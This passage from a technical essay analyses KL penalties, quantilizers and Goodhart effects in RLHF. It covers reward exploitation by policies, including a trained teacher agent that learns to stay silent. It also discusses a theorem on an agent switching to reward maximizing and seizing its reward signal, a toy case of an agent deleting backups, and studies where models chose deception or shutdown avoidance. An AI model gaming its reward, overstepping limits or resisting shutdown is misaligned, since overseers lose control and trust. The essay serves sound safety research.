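Even a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a policy to give the one-in-a-million answer about 0.16% of the time, nearly 1,600 times as often as the reference model does. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.99 and can make any given answer at most about 1% more likely than it is under the reference model.

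### When the exponential tilt reaches the worst case

The target of KL-regularized fine-tuning is the exponential tilt, not the most dangerous policy at a given divergence. The tilt favours the disaster only if the disaster scores well. If every other answer gets the same score, the tilt multiplies the odds of the disaster by exp(gap/β), where the gap is how far the disaster outscores the rest. The worst-case probability of 0.203 means odds of about 0.255, which is 255,000 times the original odds, and ln 255,000 is 12.45. So the tilt is the worst-case policy when the disaster outscores everything else by about 12.45β.

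| Gap | Probability of the disaster | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10β | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 12.45β | 20% | 2.30 |
| 15β | 77% | 10.0 |

With β = 0.1, the gap in the third row is 1.25 points. On the usual scale for reward models, that corresponds to a predicted 78% chance that a person prefers the disastrous answer, so the reward model's error does not have to be extreme.

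The tilt is safer than the quantilizer when the gap is below 2.3β, because it then multiplies the disaster's probability by less than ten, while the quantilizer multiplies the probability of any answer in the top tenth by ten. The tilt also raises the probabilities of other high-scoring answers, which limits the disaster's share. If those other answers' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1, the disaster's probability rises only if it scores more than 5 points above average.

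### What a KL limit does guarantee

A limit on KL divergence does restrict expected harm, provided that extreme harm is rare enough under the reference model. The result behind this is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms* (2022) writes out in full. It is the same inequality that gives the evidence lower bound in the Bayesian derivation, with a multiple of the cost, λ · c, in place of the reward. Rearranged, it becomes

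E_policy[c] ≤ ( KL + ln E_ref[exp(λ · c)] ) / λ

for every positive λ. The designer can use whichever λ gives the lowest ceiling.

In the trading example, the $1 trillion crash contributes $1 million to the expected cost of a decision under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises this to at most $10 million. For a policy with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, the tightest bound from the inequality is $203 billion. The KL divergence alone can't give a tighter bound, because the policy that crashes the market about one time in five has this divergence and reaches the bound.

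The inequality is much more useful for ordinary costs. Suppose an assistant's small mistakes cost $10 per task on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $1. At 2.30 nats, the expected cost under any policy is at most $12.15, while a ratio bound of 10 on its own guarantees only that it will stay below $100. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the general version for rewards. If the rewards' tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ · √(2 · KL), whatever algorithm trained it. The same argument applies to costs.

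The KL bound is finite only if E_ref[exp(λ · c)], the exponential moment of the cost, is finite for some positive λ. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) states the inequality only for functions whose exponential has a finite average under the reference distribution. Taylor's bound needs only a finite expected cost under the reference distribution, because it multiplies that cost by 1/q.

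This difference matters because the cost represents harm that the designer has failed to describe. A designer can perhaps judge that people do little harm on average, but it is harder to judge how fast the probability of an unknown harm falls as its size increases. A q-quantilizer also has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so it satisfies the Donsker–Varadhan bound as well as Taylor's. It gets less proxy reward than the tilt at the same divergence.

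### Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and many financial returns are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A heavy-tailed cost always has an infinite exponential moment.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (NeurIPS 2024), Kwa and colleagues apply this distinction to the reward. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

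The proof works by moving a little probability onto very high rewards. Suppose that under the reference model the reward is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x², which makes the average reward 2. Under a new policy, the reward exceeds a threshold t with probability 50/t. Rewards above t average 2t, so they contribute 100 to the new policy's average reward, whatever t is.

| Threshold t | Reference model exceeds t | Policy exceeds t | Density ratio above t | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward |
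|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 0.49 | 102 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 5 million | 0.007 | 102 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 500 million | 0.0001 | 102 |

The policy needs less and less probability to get its 100 points, and the divergence depends on the density ratio only through its logarithm. With an exponential tail, where the reward exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, the logarithm grows as fast as t does. Gaining 50 points in the same way then adds close to 50 nats of divergence for any large t. The exponential distribution is therefore the border between the two cases.

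To carry the result over to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all answers that score above t by one factor and the probabilities of all other answers by another. A language model can produce any such distribution over whole answers through its token probabilities. The resulting policy nearly always copies the reference model, but on rare occasions behaves like a quantilizer with a very small q. An actual quantilizer with q = 0.1 cannot get an average reward above 6.3 in this example.

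If the true utility is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the divergence goes to zero. In that limit, the whole gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the policy in the theorem is neither better nor worse than the reference model. The outcome can be much worse if true utility is also heavy-tailed. Under the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a co-author replied to a question about this case that the expected utility could be anything, because KL divergence hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity.

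Blanchet and Murthy (2016) had reached a similar conclusion outside AI, in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*. They wanted safe estimates of rare extremes, such as the wind speed a skyscraper will face once in 1,000 years, so they looked for the worst case among all distributions close to a fitted model. When they measured closeness by KL divergence, even a tiny neighbourhood typically included distributions with an infinite mean or variance. They considered such worst cases too pessimistic to be useful.

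### Light tails, and the assumption of independence

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. They show that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The reason is that exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the tilt acts on each separately. For example, if V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average under the tilt is 1/β, or 10 for β = 0.1. Large errors add to the divergence but do not reduce this average.

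Without independence, light tails are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V again has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact when V is below −1 or above 1, and between those values it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility, so the proxy looks fair. But a proxy score above 6 then comes from a mediocre answer with a lucky error about a million times as often as from an excellent answer. However hard one selects, the average true utility never exceeds 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

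Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the dependence between true utility and the proxy's error more systematically. They model optimization as keeping only cases whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If utility and error are jointly normal and utility varies more than the error, true utility rises without limit, whatever the correlation between them. But if the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where true utility is lowest, selection can drive true utility down to its minimum. In the example they construct, this surprisingly happens faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

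Heavy tails also make quantilizers less useful. A quantilizer keeps only the scores above a threshold, and Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, true utility falls back to its original average as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can safely be when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Choosing among fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive if the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, and the figure is 14% if the correlation is 0.99. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would be far too selective in both cases. It would still satisfy Taylor's bound, but it might do less good than one with a larger q.

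### The tails of real reward models

Whether this applies to RLHF depends partly on the tails of reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and others written by a chat model, and compared the distribution of scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also ran an automated search for texts with unusually high scores, because random samples provide little information about the far end of a tail.

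The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for the chat model's answers were approximately normal, and those are more relevant because a chat model is a realistic reference model. The search found high-scoring texts that were extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that gave the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. A quantilizer with the same divergence would choose from the top 1/630,000 of the chat model's answers and gain much more.

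In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. So heavy tails are probably not the usual reason RLHF goes wrong today. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall during optimization anyway, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility explains this.

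These light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are also light-tailed, and a search that leaves out nearly all possible texts cannot rule out a few with enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues also expect heavier tails when rewards come from outcomes in the world, such as trading profits, instead of from a network trained on people's preferences. Finally, the measurements cover only the tail of the proxy reward, while the one-in-a-million disaster needs only a proxy reward about 12.45β higher than its competitors', which is possible even with a light tail.

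### Limits between an average and a ceiling

KL divergence and the ratio bound are the two ends of a scale. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α = ln( Σ P(a) · (P(a)/Q(a))^(α − 1) ) / (α − 1)

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Rényi divergence of order α > 1 averages a power of the ratio instead, so large ratios count for more. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the highest density ratio as α grows without limit. For a q-quantilizer, it equals ln(1/q) at every order.

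The one-in-a-million disaster shows how much the order matters when the limit is always 2.30 nats:

| Order | Highest probability of the disaster | What must be finite under the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 20% | The average of exp(λ · cost) for some positive λ |
| 2 | 0.30% | The average of the squared cost |
| 10 | 0.0032% | The average of the cost to the power 10/9 |
| Infinite (ratio bound) | 0.001% | The average cost |

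Limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is equivalent to limiting the chi-squared divergence, already removes most of the danger. Blanchet and Murthy likewise found that orders above 1 keep the worst-case tails from becoming unreasonably heavy. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) uses Rényi divergences to bound risks such as battery failure.

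Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence of order α. The policy gives zero probability to answers that score below a threshold, and it multiplies the reference probability of every other answer by a factor proportional to the score's excess over the threshold, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At order 2, the factor is proportional to the excess itself. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the factor approaches the same value for all answers above the threshold, and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

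They also compared the penalties by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small reward model and judging the results with a stronger one. To produce heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserved the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings rose and levelled off.

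The change of scale would not have affected a quantilizer or best-of-n, which use only the ranking. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the Rényi penalties somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence when α is above 1. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a larger penalty rather than from the type of divergence used.

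In a further experiment, they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses without altering the model's scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's, and Rényi penalties reduced it. A reward model whose scores look well behaved on ordinary text can evidently produce a heavier tail on text from a policy trained to exploit its errors.

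### Bounding the reward

A designer can also keep the KL penalty and change the reward. If no score exceeds a maximum, the exponential tilt cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of

exp((maximum − average)/β)

where the average is the reference model's average reward. (The tilt divides exp(r/β) by its average over the reference model's answers, and Jensen's inequality puts that average at or above exp(average/β).) Mroueh points out that most reward models have no maximum by construction, so a designer has to impose one.

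*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes one way to do this. It replaces the raw score with the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer beats a reference answer. The new reward lies between 0 and 1. If the reference answers come from the reference model, the reward also averages one half over that model's answers, so the ceiling is exp(0.5/β). For β = 0.1, this is about 148, so the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster could rise to at most about one in 6,700.

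But the ceiling grows exponentially with 1/β. For β = 0.01, it is about 5 × 10²¹, which offers no protection. Percentile rewards, as in the method by Matrenok and colleagues, lower the ceiling to about 1/β. A disaster cannot score far above everything else on a percentile scale, because many ordinary good answers score almost as high. For β = 0.1, the probability of a disaster stays at or below about one in 100,000, as it does under the quantilizer.

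Both ceilings apply to the best policy under the penalty, which a trained network may not reach. Bounding can also make a correct reward inaccurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose actual profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If a designer bounds its reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Capping each answer's score works, but applying a bounded function to the average reward does not, because a heavy-tailed reward lets the policy push the bounded average close to its cap with almost no KL divergence. According to Kwa and colleagues, all near-optimal policies then have roughly the same true utility as the reference model.

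### Whether training finds the worst policies

Defenders of the KL penalty can accept this mathematics and still doubt that it matters much. The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but training would still have to find one. Kwa and colleagues concede that their policies are one family among many that earn a high reward. They think reward and divergence will more likely both grow during training, in which case true utility may grow too.

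A policy learns from the answers it samples. A run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing a given one-in-a-million answer, unless training makes that answer more likely. In a run of two million samples, like one by Ziegler and colleagues, the chance is about 86%. An answer with a probability of one in 100 trillion, as in the last row of the heavy-tail example, would practically never be sampled.

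A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare would be easy to spot as outliers, unless a model worked out the reward function and went straight to the extreme answers, which the commenter considers much more speculative. The reply on behalf of the post accepts the criticism and says that such a policy might be difficult to tell from the reference model, where the earlier claim was that it might be impossible. The reply still raises a concern about future forms of reinforcement learning that optimize better, including in situations that never occur in training, and are harder for people to monitor.

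The point about outliers is convincing for the extreme rewards in the theorem, but less so for the disaster that outscores competing answers by 1.25 points, since nobody would notice such a score in a training log. The main protection against that disaster is competition from other high-scoring answers.

Kwa and colleagues also argue that training could drift toward more extreme exploits and worse normal answers. Suppose a policy can change how good its normal answers are, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the policy reaches a cap on KL divergence, it can make the exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or letting its normal answers get worse. When most of the reward comes from exploits, the policy loses much less reward by letting its normal answers get worse than by exploiting less often. This is only a toy model, and it assumes that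 the policy has already discovered exploits whose rewards have no practical limit.

The defenders' reply is a reasonable prediction about current training runs, and the light tails of current reward models support it. Taylor's assurance is different because it holds even if the search for high scores is perfect. A developer also cannot confirm the prediction just by checking that the measured divergence is low, because developers estimate KL divergence from a sample of the policy's answers. If a policy exploits its reward in one of every 200,000 answers on average, about 95% of samples of 10,000 answers would contain no exploits.

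## Whether the reference model is a safe starting point

A quantilizer's ceiling and a KL penalty give little protection if the distribution they tie a policy to is already dangerous. Taylor assumed a base distribution that does little harm on average, as ordinary people's actions might, but a reference model at best imitates people.

The trusted policy is the behaviour of people whom the designer trusts to avoid certain bad outcomes. The imitator is a model that has learned to predict what those people do from a record of their past behaviour. The reference model is whichever model the KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned policy close to.

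A reference model's training determines whom it imitates. A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote much of the internet, who were not selected for good conduct. An instruction-tuned model also imitates the contractors who wrote its example answers. A checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning no longer imitates anyone in particular.

### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

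KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, under which two towns that are each 10 kilometres from a third are at most 20 kilometres apart. A policy can therefore be close to an imitator that is close to the trusted people, and still be infinitely far from those people.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose heads is the bad outcome and the trusted policy never produces it. The imitator gives heads a probability of 0.005, and the fine-tuned policy is an exact copy of the imitator. Then

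- KL(trusted ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats
- KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(policy ‖ trusted) = infinity, because the policy sometimes does what the trusted policy never does.

Fine-tuning changed nothing in this example, so the whole problem comes from the imitation. Training an imitator makes KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, but this is an average over things the trusted people do, so it barely rises when the imitator gives a little probability to things they never do. A safety guarantee would need KL(imitator ‖ trusted) to be small, and developers can't measure that without knowing how likely the people were to produce whatever the model writes.

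### A reward maximizer inside a careful imitator

Cohen and colleagues then show that even an ideal imitator has this fault. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that weights every computer program that could have produced the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations have an advantage. Programs that predict the data well then gain weight at the expense of the others.

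The imitator first learns from the actions of trusted people. An agent then acts in their place to maximize a proxy reward, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over all remaining timesteps. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can only keep it permanently by seizing control of the reward signal.

The theorem shows that once some simple event has happened for the first time, for any reward target below the maximum, some policy exceeds the target from then on with a KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator. (The paper prints Δ/ln 2, a looser bound than its proof gives.) Δ is the length in bits of code that describes the event, the reward function and the target, and searches for a policy that reaches the target. It does not depend on how long the agent will run or on how safely the people being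 imitated behaved.

To see why, suppose the event is the agent's clock showing the year 2040. Any program that predicts the people has a modified copy that makes the same predictions until 2040 and afterwards predicts the actions of a reward maximizer. The copy is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Data from before 2040 cannot change the ratio between their weights, because both programs predict that data equally well.

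Every program has a modified copy like this, so when 2040 arrives, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict a reward maximizer. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximizer gives it. This means the maximizer's density ratio relative to the imitator is at most 2^Δ, and its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · ln 2.

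The agent incurs this KL penalty only once, however long it goes on maximizing. It can also copy the imitator until 2040 without any penalty and keep its whole KL budget for the switch to maximizing.

The size of the bound depends on Δ. If the extra code took 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, the bound would be about 5,500 nats. Fine-tuning adds far less KL divergence than that on one answer, but an agent that adds 10 nats on each of 1,000 answers reaches 10,000 nats and exceeds the bound. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time with a high limit on total KL divergence.

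### Why more training data helps so slowly

More data about the trusted people makes the imitator better in familiar situations, but the proof requires only one event that has not happened yet. As time passes, the simplest events happen, and the remaining ones take longer to describe. This raises Δ, and with it the divergence a designer could safely allow.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is eventually slower than any computable function that grows without limit, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. Their proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is itself a new event. Most large numbers need long descriptions, but some, like 10¹⁰⁰, have very short ones, and there is always a larger number like this.

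The next simple new event may come long after any real agent has stopped running, so the proof alone does not show that such events will keep happening in practice. As evidence that they will, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets. They concede that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but they treat it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction and expect the problem to matter more as real systems come closer to that.

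Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others, can be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the agent raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected reward, even if the base policy perfectly copies the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

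### The silent teacher

In the version from a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, Cohen and colleagues write that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure the theorem describes. They looked for a milder form of it in Mixtral-8x7B, a capable open model.

The base model played the student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher, with the same base model as its reference. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and these scores were the agent's reward. In ordinary conversations, happy students may well have good teachers, but maximizing cheerfulness is not what we want from a teacher.

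An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation. They ran four experiments with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to get much reward.

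With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each of the student's empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for a complete switch to silence, but the teacher used almost all of it to move in that direction, with moderate success.

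Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several silences, the base model assigns high probability to more silence, so continuing adds almost no divergence. This resembles the one-time increase in the theorem.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget, and it preferred the untrained base model to both:

| Comparison | Usual winner | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
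|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | Base model | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | Base model | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies became more frequent with a total budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. A model's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total divergence.

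The experiment is good evidence that a policy can exploit a simple pattern in its reference model while staying close to that model in KL divergence, but weaker evidence about imitation error. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher stays silent like this in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from real teachers. That seems likely, but they did not measure how often teachers stay silent. They add that the simplicity of silence does not come from its high reward, so the experiment does not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

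### A quantilizer over the same imitator

A quantilizer has the same problem, even though it limits every density ratio. The limit is relative to the imitator, so the quantilizer can multiply by up to that limit whatever probability the imitator gives to a bad action, even if the trusted people would never take that action.

Suppose a company's server administrators would never delete the backups to free up disk space, but the imitator gives this action a probability of 0.001. This can happen even if the imitator has never seen a bad example. If it starts with no idea how often administrators delete backups, and then sees 998 decisions in which nobody does, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 for the next decision. If the proxy reward counts only free disk space, deleting the backups will score very well.

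| Policy | Highest probability of deleting the backups |
|---|---|
| Trusted people | 0 |
| Imitator | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% |
| Any policy within 2.30 nats of the imitator | 43% |

Taylor's bound still holds relative to the imitator, but it fails at every q relative to the people being imitated, because their figure is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The bound relative to the imitator is useful anyway, as the last row shows.

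The proof of the theorem leads to a similar conclusion, though Cohen and colleagues do not discuss quantilizers there. The reward-maximizing policy's density ratio never exceeds 2^Δ, so an agent limited only by that ceiling on its whole sequence of actions can get at least as much proxy reward. A quantilizer with q = 2^−Δ is therefore no safer than the KL-limited agent in this case.

A larger q does help. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator may give the reward maximizer a weight of only about one in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make it at most ten times as likely. Such mild selection avoids most of the danger the theorem describes, but it can still make the imitator's more ordinary mistakes up to ten times as likely.

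### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that never gives an action more probability than the people do, a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also keeps many models of the people it imitates, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns, rather than averaging the models' predictions. With the remaining probability, it asks a person what to do.

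With two plausible models of equal weight, it works like this:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old files | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Buy more storage | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | – | 0.1 |

The averaging imitator deletes the backups one time in 20. The cautious one never does, but it asks for help one time in ten.

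The imitator ranks the models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough, the correct model very probably stays in the plausible set forever. As long as it does, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action cannot exceed the true probability that the people would take it.

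A policy's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Using the imitator as the base distribution would also restore a quantilizer's guarantee, because each output's probability would be at most 1/q times the imitator's, and so at most 1/q times the people's.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which it recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly do not match their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the employee it imitates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that involved a client request.

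They also prove that the cubed probability of the imitator asking a question has a finite sum over all time, so the probability falls towards zero. But the imitator may never stop asking. If the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would be finite, yet the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The guarantee requires the correct model of human behaviour to be among those the imitator considers, but keeping track of all plausible models is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards such an imitator. They hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

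*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical method that works on a similar principle. The designer takes several models and states how many are safe, say two out of three, without knowing which. The program draws an answer from one of the models at random and computes its probability under each of them. In the two-out-of-three case, it accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. It never returns an answer that only one model could have produced, because the two lowest probabilities are then zero. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

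Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models. R plays much the same role as 1/q in Taylor's bound, although the program does not select for reward. But the bound is still relative to the risk of models rather than people. If all three models learned from similar text and give the deletion of backups a probability of 0.001, requiring them to agree does not reduce that risk. Even harmless models often spread their probability over different answers, and the program then frequently gives no answer.

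A more basic objection is that imitation limits what an AI can achieve. In a forum discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter thought the plan would work only until somebody wanted an AI to do what people can't. Another answered that extrapolating from past rewards has limits too. A third thought rewards extrapolate further than behaviour does, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but they have no plan for much more.

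### The case for a predictive model as the base

Defenders of ordinary reference models can cite *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, which says that bizarre, unintended solutions were very common in the game-playing programs of the 2010s but are fairly uncommon in language models. It considers imitation of people as one explanation, along with greater scale and better training objectives.

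One forum commenter argues that developers could now easily build a quantilizer by sampling from a pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning. The commenter expects such a system to be safe but not very capable, provided that the model correctly predicts a safe distribution. Cohen and colleagues dispute that condition. Their argument does not make the idea useless, because a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 increases the imitator's errors at most tenfold.

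A reference model that gives good answers a reasonable probability also has a practical benefit, because training needs fewer samples to find useful behaviour. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how many samples a training algorithm must draw from its models to find a nearly optimal policy. In its framework, the number grows at least in proportion to the highest density ratio of the optimal policy, unless β is large enough that exp(maximum reward/β) is smaller. If the best policy has to make some answers a million times more likely, training may need on the order of a million samples. A good reference model also lets a designer keep a low ceiling on the density ratio.

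Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior, so they can accept a model that gives some probability to bad answers, which the reward is supposed to remove. Taylor's guarantee has to hold even when the reward fails to remove them.

### How reference models behave before reinforcement learning

The case for human text as a safe base has another weakness. A language model acting as an AI assistant may be predicting what an AI would do rather than what a person would do, and human text includes a lot of fiction and research about AIs that deceive their makers.

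Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text matters by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data. They then gave the models scenarios about subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. They wrote extra training documents about many of the scenarios but none about the rest, to check whether the effect would carry over to new scenarios.

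| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training data. A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45% rate may partly reflect that a fairly small model could not tell the options apart. But the much lower rates in the second and fourth rows, including on held-out scenarios, show that the text about AI affected the model's choices.

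Instruction tuning did not remove the misalignment that models acquired in pretraining. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO, and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary web text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained with text about well-behaved AIs. The fine-tuning data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking, so better-matched data might have reduced misalignment further.

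In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference for harmful requests. They filtered the pretraining data, rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, and added examples of refusals. After instruction tuning, attempts to get harmful output from their 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% with standard pretraining. However, the safer model also refused some harmless requests.

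At rates like these, a ratio bound offers almost no protection. If a reference model makes a bad choice 34% of the time, a quantilizer with q of 0.34 or less could make it every time. A good reward model would give most such choices a low score, and training would then make them rarer. But if the reward model wrongly gives a bad choice a high score, lowering the reference model's rate from 34% to 9% would still allow the quantilizer to make that choice every time unless q is above 0.09.

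## Whether the guarantee holds over many actions

Even with a safe reference model, Taylor's bound covers only a single decision. Early RLHF fit this setting fairly well because the model gave one scored answer to each prompt. An agent built on a language model may take hundreds of actions on one task, reading the result of each before choosing the next. Its designer has to decide whether to limit each action or the whole run.

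### Quantilizing each step

Taylor's 2015 post uses a pair of games to compare the two options. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as utility. The base distribution is uniform for both numbers, and q is 0.125.

A quantilizer that treats the games separately picks a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. Pairs with both numbers in that range have a base probability of 0.125 × 0.125, or 1/64, so each becomes 64 times as likely. A quantilizer that treats the two games as one decision samples from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the first quantilizer's expected harm is 64 times the base distribution's, and the second's is 8 times.

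The first agent also earns more, averaging a total of 1.875 compared with 1.67. A quantilizer that ranked whole pairs with q = 1/64 would average 1.88. Quantilizing each game with q = 0.125 is therefore almost the same as quantilizing the pair with q = 1/64.

In general, the probabilities of successive actions multiply, as those of the tokens in an answer do. If the agent makes no action more than 1/q times as likely at any step, then after T steps

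P(sequence) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ · base(sequence)

The environment's responses between actions do not affect this ceiling, because they have the same probabilities whichever policy is acting.

| Steps | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
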